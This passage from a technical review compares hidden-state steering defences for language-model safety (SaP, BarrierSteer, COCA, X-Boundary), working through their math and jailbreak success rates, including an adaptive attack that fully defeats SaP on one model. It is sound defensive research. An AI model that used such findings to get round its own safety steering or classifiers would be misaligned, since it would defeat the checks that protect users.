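The encoder also changes the shape of the boundary. Each feature is zero on one side of a flat boundary in hidden-state space and rises steadily on the other. Where the same features stay active, z is a linear function of h and each facet is flat. When a feature turns on or off, the facet changes slope. In terms of the hidden state, a facet's constraint is

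w_k·ReLU(Ah + d) ≤ c_k

This is piecewise linear, which means that its boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases.

In the disc example, let the encoder have four features: ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). Their sum is |x| + |y|. A single facet with all four weights equal to 1 and c = 1.5 gives

|x| + |y| ≤ 1.5

This region is a diamond in hidden-state space, and its four sides all come from a single facet in feature space. It contains the whole disc and excludes the four outer points, where the sum is 2.

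Now swap the labels, so that the outer points are safe and the disc is unsafe. No number of linear constraints on h can describe this safe set, as the earlier example showed. Setting all four weights to −1 and c to −1.5 solves the problem with the same encoder:

|x| + |y| ≥ 1.5

The safe set is now the diamond's edge and everything outside it. This set is not convex, even though it comes from one flat facet in feature space.

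A proposition in *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016) implies that a facet with no negative weights always gives a convex region of hidden states, because each ReLU feature is convex and a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex. If some weights are negative, the region may not be convex, though it sometimes is. For example, −ReLU(x) ≤ −1 is the same as x ≥ 1, which is a halfspace. SaP's loss does not require the weights to be non-negative.

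Tran and colleagues describe SaP as limited to linear classifiers and linear boundaries. This is true for the feature vector z but not for the hidden state h, which is the vector that both SaP and BarrierSteer change. The abstract of *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) also places SaP's linear constraints in the hidden space, although the paper's formal definition applies them to the encoder's output. SaP is nonlinear by the definition of a probe used earlier, because it is a neural network with one hidden layer and several outputs. Comparing SaP with BarrierSteer therefore means comparing two nonlinear boundaries, and a win for either would be little evidence about whether flat boundaries are enough.

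### Moving an unsafe state

When a hidden state breaks a facet during generation, SaP looks for a nearby state that breaks none. Ideally it would solve

minimise ‖h′ − h‖₁ subject to w_k·ReLU(Ah′ + d) ≤ c_k for every k

The L1 size, ‖h′ − h‖₁, is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. Minimising it tends to concentrate the change in a few coordinates. The projection formula for a single halfspace instead minimises ordinary distance, which spreads the change out. For the constraint 3x + 4y ≤ 5, that formula moved (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8), a total change of 2.4 + 3.2 = 5.6. The smallest change in L1 size that satisfies the constraint moves only y, the coordinate with the larger weight, and gives (3, −1), a total change of 5.

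No such simple formula works for SaP, because the slope of each facet changes at every crease and the safe region may not be convex. Chen and colleagues replace the strict requirement with a penalty and minimise

‖h′ − h‖₁ + λ Σₖ max(0, w_k·ReLU(Ah′ + d) − c_k)

They run 100 steps of gradient descent on this for each token that needs it, which slows generation. The number λ sets how heavily a violation is penalized compared with a change to the state, and a small change in λ can change the result completely. In the two-coordinate example, lowering y by one unit adds 1 to the first term and reduces the violation by 4, so it lowers the total only if 4λ is greater than 1. The best choice therefore switches from leaving the unsafe state where it is to repairing it completely as λ rises past 0.25.

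Even with a large λ, 100 steps may end before reaching the best answer, or may reach only a local optimum. SaP therefore cannot guarantee that a corrected state satisfies the linear constraints, as LiSeCo can with its exact formula.

### The attack results

Chen and colleagues tested SaP on three open models with attacks from HarmBench. The average attack success rates were:

| Model | Without SaP | With SaP |
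|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

The models kept their performance on standard tasks, including MMLU.

One of the nine attacks accounts for about 11.1 of the 11.81 points in the Qwen average. That attack, an adaptive one, succeeded 100% of the time with SaP in place, while the other eight succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. Without it, SaP's results on Qwen would be similar to its results on Llama. But a real attacker can choose which attack to use, including this one.

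A very low average is more reassuring because it limits how often any single attack could have succeeded. If all nine attacks count equally, Llama's average of 0.26% means that no attack succeeded more than about 2.3% of the time. Ministral's average is higher, so one attack could have succeeded up to 29% of the time.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that steering made some of Ministral's outputs incoherent. Garbled text contains no usable instructions for causing harm, so a judge will usually count it as a successful defence. Some of the fall from 55.77% to 3.25% may therefore come from SaP garbling answers rather than turning them into sensible refusals. MMLU is unlikely to reveal this damage, because its questions are mostly harmless and should seldom trigger a correction.

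### How many facets, and what they detect

Chen and colleagues trained SaP with between 1 and 60 facets on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labelled with 14 categories of harm. The defence's effectiveness levelled off at about 20 to 30 facets, and accuracy at separating safe from unsafe examples levelled off at about 30 to 40. One facet is clearly too few for this dataset, even with the encoder in front of it.

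Training used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", yet individual facets came to respond to particular kinds of harm. The paper's opening illustration has facets for child abuse, fraud and misinformation, and shows a request for fabricated content triggering one of them. The entropy term partly explains this, since it favors spreading unsafe examples over the facets. But it doesn't determine how the examples divide, and they could have split by length or writing style. They split partly by topic, which suggests that different harms occupy different parts of the feature space.

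Such a facet may still detect the topic instead of the harm. If training contains few safe answers about child abuse, a facet that fires on every mention of it will have a low loss, but it will also disturb advice to a worried parent. The labels can therefore help us guess where a false alarm came from, but they don't show that a facet has learned what makes an answer harmful. Some of SaP's facets stayed inactive and have no interpretation.

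Uehara and colleagues found a related redundancy when they trained a separate polytope for each BeaverTails category. For categories such as discrimination and violence, the facets added to a polytope for Qwen2-1.5B were near copies of existing ones. They increased the number of facets that each unsafe example violated but did not change accuracy.

They then replaced SaP's encoder with a sparse autoencoder, which has a similar encoder plus a decoder that reconstructs the hidden state from the features. They clustered the unsafe examples in this feature space and started one facet at each cluster. Two facets then worked best for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B and 10 of the 14 on Qwen2-1.5B. Two facets for each of 14 categories would make 28, close to the number at which SaP's defence levelled off, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for this to be more than suggestive.

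On the smaller model, this saving came with lower accuracy in 9 of the 14 categories, where the best polytope with the autoencoder did worse than the best one with randomly placed facets. For child abuse, accuracy fell from 93.1% with five facets to 83.3% with two. On Qwen3.5-9B the autoencoder version scored about 95% to 99%, but Uehara and colleagues had no results for randomly placed facets on that model, so the high scores may be due more to the model than to the method.

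They interpret the result as suggestive evidence that safety boundaries have a simple linear description in the autoencoder's feature space. The boundary could still be bent in the hidden state, since their encoder uses ReLU and continues to train along with the facets. The experiments measured only classification, using the states of Qwen3.5-9B after its last layer. A probe there can use everything the network has computed, but no later layers remain to process a correction.

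Uehara and colleagues also tried curved facets. In their cone version, a state is unsafe if the direction to it from the cone's tip lies within a certain angle of the cone's axis. An angle of 90 degrees gives a flat facet. When trained on all 14 categories together, with 36 constraints, the cones were 95.6% accurate, compared with 94.0% for the flat polytope.

Curvature probably doesn't explain most of that gap. The polytope's weight vectors differed in length by a factor of more than three, which gave some facets much more influence than others. The cone method rescales its vectors to equal length, as does a third version that uses cylinders. During training, 27 of the 36 cylinders shrank to a radius of exactly zero, which left each of those with only a pair of parallel flat boundaries. This mostly flat classifier was 95.0% accurate, one percentage point better than the polytope and 0.6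 points worse than the cones.

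## Learning a curved boundary from labelled examples

BarrierSteer replaces SaP's encoder and facets with small neural networks that each compute a value of b directly from a hidden state. Tran and colleagues credit much of its success to the curved boundary these networks can learn. But Chen and colleagues had already tried steering with an ordinary neural classifier instead of their polytope, and it did much worse. Both groups have experimental support, but their experiments differ in more than the shape of the boundary.

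### From labelled answers to labelled states

Tran and colleagues attack each model with nine methods on 320 of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours, then use HarmBench's classifier to label each answer safe or unsafe. They record each answer token's hidden state at layer 20 and give it the label of the whole answer. This produces about 2.75 million labelled states per model. Chen and colleagues labelled their HarmBench states the same way.

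The share of states labelled unsafe depends on how easily each model can be made to give unsafe answers. It is 54% for Ministral-8B, 24% for Gemma-2-9B, 15% for Qwen2-1.5B and under 4% for Llama-2-7B. On Llama's data, a function that labelled every state safe would be right 96% of the time. The millions of states are also far from independent, since hundreds can come from one answer and share one judgement.

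Every prompt in this training set asks for something harmful, so the safe answers are presumably refusals and failed attempts, with few examples of a model helping with ordinary requests. A barrier trained on this data could learn to separate complying from refusing, which isn't quite the same as separating harmful from harmless.

### The loss and the networks

BarrierSteer uses four networks by default, b₁ to b₄. The training loss is

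L = Σ(safe h) Σₖ max(0, −bₖ(h)) + μ Σ(unsafe h) max(0, minₖ bₖ(h) + ε)

As in SaP, a safe state must satisfy every constraint, while an unsafe state only has to violate one, here by a small margin ε. μ sets how much the unsafe states count.

Suppose the four networks give an unsafe state the values 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8, and ε is 0.2. The smallest value is 0.1, so the loss is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 (before multiplying by μ), and training lowers only the third network's value. For a safe state with values 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.8, the loss would be 0.1 and training would raise the third network's value.

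Unlike SaP's loss, this one has a margin only on the unsafe side, so a safe state may lie exactly on the boundary. It also has no entropy term to spread the unsafe examples over the networks. Each unsafe state is assigned to whichever network already gives it the lowest value, so one network could end up with most of them.

Each network passes the hidden state through layers of 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 256 units and outputs a single number. The units use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so the slope of b changes gradually rather than abruptly. For Qwen2-1.5B, the four networks have 23.6 million parameters in total, slightly fewer than the 25.7 million in SaP's module, so parameter count doesn't explain BarrierSteer's lead over SaP. Training takes between two and ten minutes once the hidden states have been saved to disk.

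### Harmless words in harmful answers

A harmful answer might begin "Sure, here is a guide to". None of those words is harmful, but all their hidden states are labelled unsafe because the answer as a whole is harmful. Tran and colleagues justify this by arguing that a hidden state summarises the prompt and everything written so far. The state at "here" after a request for a bomb differs from the one after a request for a cake, and it is reasonable to call the first one unsafe.

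The defence has a limit. An early state contains the prompt and the opening words but not the rest of the answer, so its label is really a forecast. Imagine a group of almost identical early states, nᵤ from answers that turned out harmful and nₛ from answers that turned out safe. No function can tell them apart, so the lowest network value for all of them is some common number b. For b between −ε and 0, their total loss is

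nₛ(−b) + μnᵤ(b + ε)

This is linear in b, so its minimum is at one end. If μnᵤ is greater than nₛ, the best value of b is −ε and the whole group counts as unsafe. With μ = 1, that happens when more than half of the answers turned out harmful, and with μ = 4, when more than a fifth did. A larger μ lets the barrier react earlier but causes more false alarms on openings that would have led to harmless answers.

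Reacting early helps a steering method because it can then intervene before the model has written anything dangerous. The opposite error is harder to justify. If a model starts to comply but then changes course and gives nothing useful, the judge will probably label the answer safe, and the states from the compliant opening become examples of safe states. BarrierSteer's loss has no correction like the one Cunningham and colleagues use for harmless openings.

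### Linear probes in place of the networks

The most direct test of curvature comes from a separate BarrierSteer experiment on Qwen2-1.5B. Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm in WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts and answers, and combined all 14 during generation. They then repeated the training with linear probes, bₖ(h) = wₖ·h + cₖ, on the same data. The share of harmful answers on 1,120 held-out prompts was 22.77% without steering, and with steering it was:

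| Rule for combining the 14 barriers | Linear probes | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| A smooth version of their minimum | 2.89% | 0.86% |
| All 14 constraints at once | 8.87% | 1.82% |
| Only the two most violated | 12.44% | 10.60% |

The networks outperformed the linear probes under every combination rule. With the smooth minimum, the model gave about 10 harmful answers when steered with the networks and about 32 when steered with the linear probes. The linear probes, whose boundaries are flat, still removed 87% of the harmful answers that the unsteered model gave. The combination rule mattered at least as much as the curve, because linear probes under the best rule did far better than networks under the worst.

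A linear probe for this model has 1,537 parameters, while one of the networks has 5.9 million. This mismatch doesn't invalidate the test, because extra parameters could not make a linear function curve. But the test doesn't show how much curvature is needed, and a network with a few dozen hidden units might do as well as the large one.

The steering strength is a more serious problem. This experiment set α to 1 and measured only harmful answers. When the same model used barriers trained on HarmBench, also with α = 1, it refused 76.9% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 27.6% without steering, and its MMLU score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. The two experiments used different barriers, so the side effects may differ. But at this strength, barriers can lower the harmful rate by disrupting nearly everything the model does, and the networks may have produced fewer harmful answers partly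 because they disrupted more. Over-refusal scores for both versions would show whether this happened.

### Better classifiers that steered worse

Chen and colleagues compared SaP with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network, of the same size. They trained the MLP to classify hidden states with cross-entropy, a standard loss that rewards giving the correct label a high probability. They then used it in SaP's steering procedure in place of the polytope. The attack success rates here are averages over nine attacks:

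| Model | Accuracy, SaP | Accuracy, MLP | ASR, undefended | ASR, SaP | ASR, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.24% | 97.28% | 12.92% | 0.26% | 5.06% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.82% | 92.90% | 55.77% | 3.25% | 40.55% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 83.96% | 87.56% | 27.57% | 11.81% | 16.38% |

The MLP was a better classifier than SaP on all three models but a worse defence, except against the adaptive attack, where it did about as well as SaP on Ministral and slightly better on Llama. The gap was large against GCG, an attack that uses the model's own gradients to find a string of characters that makes it comply with harmful requests. The MLP reduced GCG's success rate on Ministral from 67.5% to 60.35%, while SaP reduced it to 1.90%. Adding five more layers to the MLP didn't help.

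This result doesn't favour flat boundaries, because SaP's encoder bends its boundary too. A second experiment in the same paper removes the bend by leaving out the encoder. Averaged over seven attacks, the success rates were:

| Model | Undefended | Flat polytope | Polytope with encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.8% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 47.9% | 51.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

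Taken at face value, a curved boundary is essential on Ministral but doesn't help on Qwen, even though Tran and colleagues found that curves helped on that same model. Chen and colleagues suggest that flat facets may handle Qwen's hidden states more easily because those states have 1,536 coordinates instead of Ministral's 4,096.

Another possibility is that neither the MLP nor the flat polytope moved the hidden states far enough to change much of the text. The two defences are quite different, yet most of their results on Ministral are nearly the same: 74.3% and 73.3% against one attack, 60.4% and 60.8% against another, and 49.9% and 50.2% against a third. The flat polytope's results on Llama and Ministral also show no variation across five training runs, to the precision reported. Five separately trained defences would be unlikely to fail at exactly the same rate if they were changing the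 model's answers.

### Why a good classifier can fail to move anything

SaP's steering procedure minimises the size of the change plus λ times the remaining violation. Take a state with a single coordinate, x = 3, and the safe set x ≤ 1. Two barrier functions describe it equally well:

b(x) = 1 − x and b(x) = 0.01(1 − x)

The two functions classify every point identically, but the second has a slope 100 times shallower. With λ = 4 and the first function, moving x one unit towards safety adds 1 to the distance term and lowers the penalty by 4, so the procedure moves the state all the way to x = 1. With the second function, the same move lowers the penalty by only 0.04, so the procedure leaves the state where it is, still unsafe. A rule that divides by the slope would move the state to x = 1 in both cases, because it takes a longer step where the slope is shallow. BarrierSteer's update, a formula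 from control theory, divides by the slope in this way.

A push along one coordinate is therefore worthwhile in SaP only if it lowers the violation by more than 1/λ per unit. Chen and colleagues chose λ separately for each model: 0.25 for Ministral, 4 for Llama and 10 for Qwen. If the comparison versions used the same settings, a function with a shallow slope would have been least likely to move the hidden states on Ministral and most likely to on Qwen. This fits the results for the flat polytope, which had no effect on Ministral, a small effect on Llama and nearly the full effect on Qwen. However, the three models differ in other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation by tuning λ for the flat polytope or the MLP.

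The choice of loss affects the slope too. SaP's margin, which applies on both sides of a facet, was 5 for Ministral, 30 for Qwen and 60 for Llama. The facet's score must therefore rise by at least twice the margin between a safe and an unsafe example, so the function must be steep somewhere between them. Cross-entropy sets no such minimum. It also produces a probability, p = σ(s), whose slope is p(1 − p) times the slope of the underlying score s. That factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999. If the steering procedure followed the MLP's probability, its push would be weakest on the states where that probability was closest to 0 or 1. BarrierSteer avoids this because its networks output an unbounded number. Training one network with each loss and steering with both versions would test the effect of the loss directly, but this experiment remains to be done.

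Even where b has a steep slope, its gradient can point in the wrong direction. Training fixes the value of b at the examples but doesn't constrain its slope in the space between them, which a corrected state has to cross. A hundred steps of gradient descent on a deep network may find a small change that flips the classifier's output without changing what later layers do with the state, a well-known problem with image classifiers. The edited state would then be classified as safe while the text stayed harmful. SaP's facets may be less vulnerable because they have only one nonlinear layer beneath them, but this too is untested. Comparing the classifier's score after each edit with the harmfulness of the resulting answer would show how often edits fail in this way.

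Tran and colleagues did test part of the explanation that concerns the update rule. On Gemma-2-9B they varied SaP's λ from 1 to 20 with its facets fixed, and the attack success rate stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%. At least on that model, SaP's remaining failures don't come from too timid a push. They also kept BarrierSteer's learned barrier as a detector and changed only what happened when it fired:

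| Response when the barrier detects an unsafe state | ASR on Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 19.50% |
| Add a fixed steering vector | 18.17% |
| Ablate a fixed direction | 12.50% |
| BarrierSteer's own update | 0.00% |

The three defences share one classifier, so the large differences between them come from how they move the state. This is the best evidence that detecting an unsafe state and finding a good direction out of it are separate problems. Nobody has tried BarrierSteer's update with the MLP that Chen and colleagues trained, so it is unknown whether it would have worked there.

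The papers also split their data differently. Chen and colleagues trained on 80% of the attack strings from the three most effective attacks and tested against all nine, so some test behaviours had already appeared in training. Tran and colleagues kept 80 behaviours only for testing, and SaP's success rate on Ministral was 23.91% on that split. The easier split may well explain SaP's strong results in its own paper, but it doesn't explain the MLP's failure well, because the MLP had the same training and test data as SaP. A stricter split could still change their ranking, but no one has tested the MLP on one.

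The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. One shows that networks trained with a margin, combined with a rule that corrects for shallow slopes, steer better than linear probes under the same rules. The other shows that a network trained with cross-entropy steers badly under a procedure whose settings were chosen for something else.

A detector avoids these problems because it uses only the score and never the slope, so the success of probes in deployed systems does not show that steering would also work. Tran and colleagues cite Constitutional Classifiers++, the Anthropic system that runs a linear probe at every token, as evidence that classifiers on hidden states can work in production on frontier models. They do not claim the same for BarrierSteer, which they have tried only on open models of up to 9 billion parameters. The Anthropic system supports the first half of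 their method, recognising an unsafe state, though it does this with a flat boundary.

### Changing the model instead of the boundary

If a simple boundary can't separate safe states from unsafe ones, one can draw a more complicated boundary or retrain the model to make the states easier to separate. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrain the model with a method called Concept Concentration (COCA).

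COCA rewrites the training data, using GPT-4o to expand a plain refusal of each harmful request into a structured answer. Before the refusal, the answer includes reasoning about the request, a list of the concepts involved (such as "evading law enforcement") and a check for whether any of them is unsafe. The training set has 10,000 harmful instructions and 60,000 helpful ones. The hope is that a model trained to name the harmful concept before answering will learn to represent it along a simple direction, which a linear edit can then modify.

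Yang and colleagues trained two kinds of linear edit on both the plain and the rewritten data. ReFT replaces a few directions of the hidden state with a learned linear function of the whole state, and LoFiT adds a learned vector to the outputs of selected attention heads. The average success rates over six jailbreaks were:

| Model and edit | Plain data | COCA data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReFT | 44.3% | 22.4% |
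| Llama-3.1-8B, LoFiT | 44.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ReFT | 39.5% | 20.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, LoFiT | 40.0% | 16.9% |

The gain didn't weaken the model's other abilities. Llama with LoFiT scored 56.5% on GSM8K with COCA data and 54.7% without it, and Qwen's over-refusal on XSTest fell from 32.8% to 21.2%. By contrast, Affine Concept Editing, a linear edit that needs no training, lowered Llama's jailbreak rate to 9.3% but left its GSM8K score at 7.3%.

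The geometric explanation for these results is much weaker than the results. Yang and colleagues state a theorem that replacing every hidden state with the average distorts the states less than any other edit that removes all information about a harmful concept. This is false as stated. Suppose a state has two coordinates, where x is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and y is 1 or −1 at random, independently of harm. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, setting x to 0 removes all information about harm, keeps y, and changes the states by a mean squared distance of 1. Replacing both coordinates with their averages changes them by 2. Harm may be more entangled with other information in a real model, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

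A second result does not show, as intended, that COCA gathers the information about harm into one direction. It proves that the covariance between the hidden state and the label lies along the weight vector of a linear classifier trained inside the model. But for a yes-or-no label, the covariance is always a single vector, proportional to the difference between the average harmful state and the average harmless one, and information about harm can remain in other directions. In the example of the disc surrounded by four points, both groups average to the origin, so the covariance is zero even though a point's position determines its label.

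The other evidence for the geometry is a plot of harmful and helpful prompts at layer 16, projected onto two principal components, in which the two groups separate more clearly after COCA training. If a line separates them in the plot, a flat boundary also separates them in the full space, so the plot supports the claim for the prompts shown. But prompts that are mixed together in the plot before training could still have been separable by a flat boundary in the full 4,096 dimensions.

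A simpler explanation is that the model refuses more reliably because it writes out its reasoning first. Yang and colleagues also trained LoFiT on another kind of safety reasoning, which follows step-by-step guidelines but lacks COCA's structure, and got averages of 17.1% on Llama and 18.6% on Qwen. Reasoning of some kind therefore accounts for about four fifths of COCA's improvement on Llama and over nine tenths on Qwen. The concepts also contribute something, since all six jailbreaks became more successful when Yang and colleagues replaced the specific concepts with one generic phrase for all harmful prompts.

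Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, work on the hidden states directly. Their concern is with what they call boundary-safe prompts, which mention a dangerous subject innocently, such as a question about what methamphetamine does to the body. Existing defences often treat these as harmful because their hidden states lie close to harmful ones. X-Boundary fine-tunes the model with a weighted sum of three losses:

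Separate: max(0, cos(refusal state, boundary-safe state))

Erase: max(0, cos(new harmful state, old harmful state))

Retain: ‖new state − old state‖, for safe answers and refusals

Here cos is cosine similarity, so the first two losses reach zero once the vectors are at right angles. The erase loss turns each harmful state away from its original direction, and in practice most harmful states end up near the states for refusals. The separate loss can therefore keep harmful and boundary-safe states apart by pushing the states for refusals and boundary-safe answers to right angles. The first two losses dominate early in training, and the weight then shifts to the third.

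If the separation worked perfectly, a flat boundary would be enough. Let w be the average of the refusal states. Every boundary-safe state s would satisfy w·s ≤ 0, and each refusal state h would have a clearly positive w·h, as long as the refusal states point in roughly similar directions. A threshold between these values would separate the two groups. In practice the loss only encourages this separation, and only for the pairs of examples in the training set.

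Lu and colleagues compared X-Boundary with circuit breaking, an earlier method that uses the erase and retain losses without the separation. They tested both against ActorAttack, a jailbreak that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack succeeded 58.5% of the time on the original model and 16.5% of the time after either method. Over-refusal, averaged over four tests, was 9.4% originally, 34.8% with circuit breaking and 14.8% with X-Boundary. On Qwen2.5-14B, the attack's success rates after the two methods were also similar, at 23.5% and 25.0%, but the model refused 43.6% of XSTest's safe prompts with circuit breaking and 5.2% with X-Boundary.

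Some of that improvement comes from simply adding boundary-safe examples to the retained data. An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B separates the two effects:

| Training | ActorAttack ASR | XSTest over-refusal | OR-Bench over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase and retain | 15.5% | 20.4% | 34.0% |
| With boundary-safe examples | 15.5% | 18.0% | 6.3% |
| With the separate loss as well | 17.5% | 10.4% | 5.3% |

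The examples alone nearly eliminated over-refusal on OR-Bench, as expected, since they came from the same source as that test. On XSTest, which has hand-written prompts, the examples barely helped. The separate loss produced most of the improvement there, but it also raised the attack success rate by two percentage points.

Unlike steering, fine-tuning can change the answer to any prompt, even one whose hidden states were already safe. This effect was small for X-Boundary, whose scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a coding test mostly stayed within about half a point of the original model's. COCA and X-Boundary can both still be combined with a constraint at generation time. Training a linear probe on each model before and after fine-tuning would show directly whether the boundary had become flatter.

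## Enforcing a curved boundary with control barrier functions

When a barrier function marks a hidden state as unsafe, a steering method has to choose a new one. With a flat boundary, the projection formula gives the nearest safe state exactly. A curved boundary usually has no such formula, so SaP searches for a new state with 100 steps of gradient descent. BarrierSteer uses a rule from robotics that needs only the value and slope of b at one point, and computes the new state in a single step. Control theorists have proved that this rule keeps a system safe if it starts safe, but their proof assumes that the state changes smoothly, and a language model jumps from one hidden state to the next.

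### Slowing down near the boundary

Imagine a car driving towards a wall, and suppose that we control its speed directly. Let b be the distance to the wall in metres, so that the safe set is b ≥ 0. One way to avoid a crash is to let the distance shrink by at most half its current value per second. At 10 metres the car may approach at up to 5 metres per second, at 2 metres it may approach at 1 metre per second, and at the wall it may not approach at all. In symbols, with α = 0.5, the rule is

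db/dt ≥ −αb

To see why this prevents a crash, multiply b by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt [e^(αt) b] = e^(αt) (db/dt + αb) ≥ 0

The product e^(αt) b therefore never falls, which means that

b(t) ≥ b(0) e^(−αt)

The right-hand side shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. A car that starts 10 metres away is still at least 1.35 metres away after four seconds.

The same argument works for the general control system described earlier, ḣ = f(h) + g(h)u, with its drift f and correction u. By the chain rule,

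db/dt = ∇b(h)·(f(h) + g(h)u)

The gradient ∇b is the vector of slopes of b along each coordinate, and it points in the direction where b rises fastest. We call b a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every state, some u makes db/dt at least −αb. By a theorem in *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), any reasonably smooth control rule that always picks such a u makes the safe set forward invariant, as long as ∇b is never zero on the boundary.

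The idea behind control barrier functions dates to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays in its safe set exactly when b is not falling at any point of the boundary. This condition applies only at the boundary, so it doesn't determine when a controller should start braking. Some later conditions required b never to fall anywhere, which would prevent the car from approaching the wall even from a kilometre away. The CBF condition lets b fall, but limits how fast, and the limit tightens as the system nears the boundary.

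The condition also helps a system that is already outside the safe set. There b is negative, so −αb is positive and the condition forces b to rise. The inequality b(t) ≥ b(0)e^(−αt) still holds, so the violation shrinks at least exponentially. Ames and colleagues consider this important in practice, because noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of its safe set. But the return may be slow. With α = 0.1, removing 99% of a violation can take 46 units of time, which is a couple of sentences of text if one unit is one token.

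Sometimes no u satisfies the condition. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (Gacsi, Cohen and Molnar, 2025) explains that wherever the correction has no effect on b, the drift has to satisfy the condition by itself. If a state has no drift and the gradient of b is zero there, db/dt is zero for every u, even if we can move the state freely. But if the state is unsafe, the condition requires db/dt to be positive. The earlier barrier b(h) = h·h − 2.25 has this problem at the origin. BarrierSteer's training loss doesn't penalise zero gradients at unsafe states, so a learned barrier could have the same problem.

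### BarrierSteer's update

Tran and colleagues set the drift f to zero and g to the identity, which leaves ḣ = u. This is reasonable for the edit itself, because the method overwrites the hidden state and can put it anywhere. The movement that the model would have made without steering is

v = hₜ − hₜ₋₁

BarrierSteer looks for the movement u that is closest to v and satisfies the CBF condition:

minimise ‖u − v‖² subject to ∇b(hₜ)·u + αb(hₜ) ≥ 0

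The new state is h′ = hₜ₋₁ + u, which equals hₜ when u = v. Engineers call this kind of rule a safety filter. Gacsi and colleagues use one to keep an automated vehicle away from an obstacle while changing its intended course as little as possible. BarrierSteer has several barriers but by default merges them into one before this step, so a single b is enough here.

Although b is curved, the condition is linear in u, since ∇b(hₜ) and b(hₜ) are fixed once hₜ is known. The allowed movements form a halfspace. As in the projection formula, the shortest correction lies along the gradient, so u = v + s∇b for some number s. Substituting this into the condition gives

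∇b·v + s(∇b·∇b) + αb ≥ 0

and the smallest s that works is

s = max(0, −(∇b·v + αb)/(∇b·∇b))

Because hₜ₋₁ + v = hₜ, the new state is

h′ = hₜ + s∇b(hₜ)

Like older methods, BarrierSteer adds a steering vector, but it computes the vector's direction and length separately for each hidden state. Multiplying b by 10 doesn't change the vector, because the factors of 10 cancel.

The step v can be split into a part along ∇b and a part perpendicular to it. When the formula makes a correction, it keeps the perpendicular part and replaces the part along ∇b with a movement of length α|b|/‖∇b‖ towards safety. The steering strength α affects only this movement. The formula removes the harmful part of the step at any α, which may be why BarrierSteer still cut the attack success rate on Qwen2-1.5B from 23.89% to 0.20% with α as low as 0.001.

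The extra movement can become very large where b is nearly flat. For b(h) = h·h − 1 and α = 0.1, the slope of b at the state (0.01, 0) is only 0.02, and the formula moves the state about 5 units outwards from a disc of radius 1.

BarrierSteer applies the formula only if b(hₜ) is negative, so it intervenes less often than a standard safety filter. With the same barrier, a jump from (2, 0) to (1.1, 0) ends in a safe state, where b = 0.21, but moves toward the disc so fast that ∇b·v + αb is −1.96. A standard filter would slow this jump. BarrierSteer leaves all safe states unchanged, so it gives up the early slowing that the CBF condition was designed to provide.

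### Three jumps

Let b(h) = h·h − 1, so the unsafe states fill the disc of radius 1, and let α = 0.1. The gradient of b is 2h.

| Previous state | Model's next state | b there | ∇b·v + αb | State after the update | b there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | −0.75 | −1.075 | (1.575, 0) | 1.48 |
| (0.6, 0) | (0.5, 0) | −0.75 | −0.175 | (0.675, 0) | −0.54 |
| (1.2, 0) | (0.3, 0.9) | −0.10 | 1.07 | (0.3, 0.9) | −0.10 |

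In the first row, v = (−1, 0) and the gradient at (0.5, 0) is (1, 0). The condition fails by 1.075, so s = 1.075 and the state moves to (1.575, 0), which is safe. The boundary is at 1, so a much shorter push would have been enough.

The second row has the same unsafe state but a different starting point. Here v = (−0.1, 0), the condition fails by 0.175, and the state moves to (0.675, 0), which is better than before but still unsafe. In both rows the formula cancels the inward step and adds 0.075 to the previous state, so the result depends mostly on whether the previous state was safe. Running the update again on (0.675, 0) wouldn't help, because the step from (0.6, 0) already points outwards and the condition holds with 0.047 to spare.

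The third row starts in a safe state and ends in an unsafe one, yet the update does nothing. The gradient at (0.3, 0.9) is (0.6, 1.8) and v is (−0.9, 0.9), so ∇b·v = 1.08. Adding αb = −0.01 gives 1.07, which satisfies the condition. The straight line between the two states enters the disc a quarter of the way along, is deepest two thirds of the way along, and is heading out again by the time it reaches (0.3, 0.9). The formula checks the direction of travel only at the end point, where b is rising quickly, so it makes no correction.

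### Where the guarantee stops

The main theorem in Tran and colleagues' paper says that the update satisfies the CBF condition at hₜ, and that the safe set is therefore locally forward invariant. If h is the state before the update and h′ the state after it, their proof concludes that

b(h′) ≥ b(h) e^(−α)

The first claim is correct wherever the gradient isn't zero, because the formula solves the minimisation exactly. The second claim requires the condition to hold throughout the movement, because the exponential bound comes from integrating db/dt over time, but the update enforces the condition only at a single point. For the bound to hold in the third row, b would have to rise from −0.10 to at least −0.0905, but the state doesn't move.

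The theorem assumes that smooth local motion approximates one step of generation well. The third jump breaks that assumption, so it doesn't refute the theorem. How often real hidden states break it is an empirical question, but there is little reason to expect small steps. Two consecutive tokens can be a comma and a noun, and the state at each reflects the information the model uses to predict a different next word.

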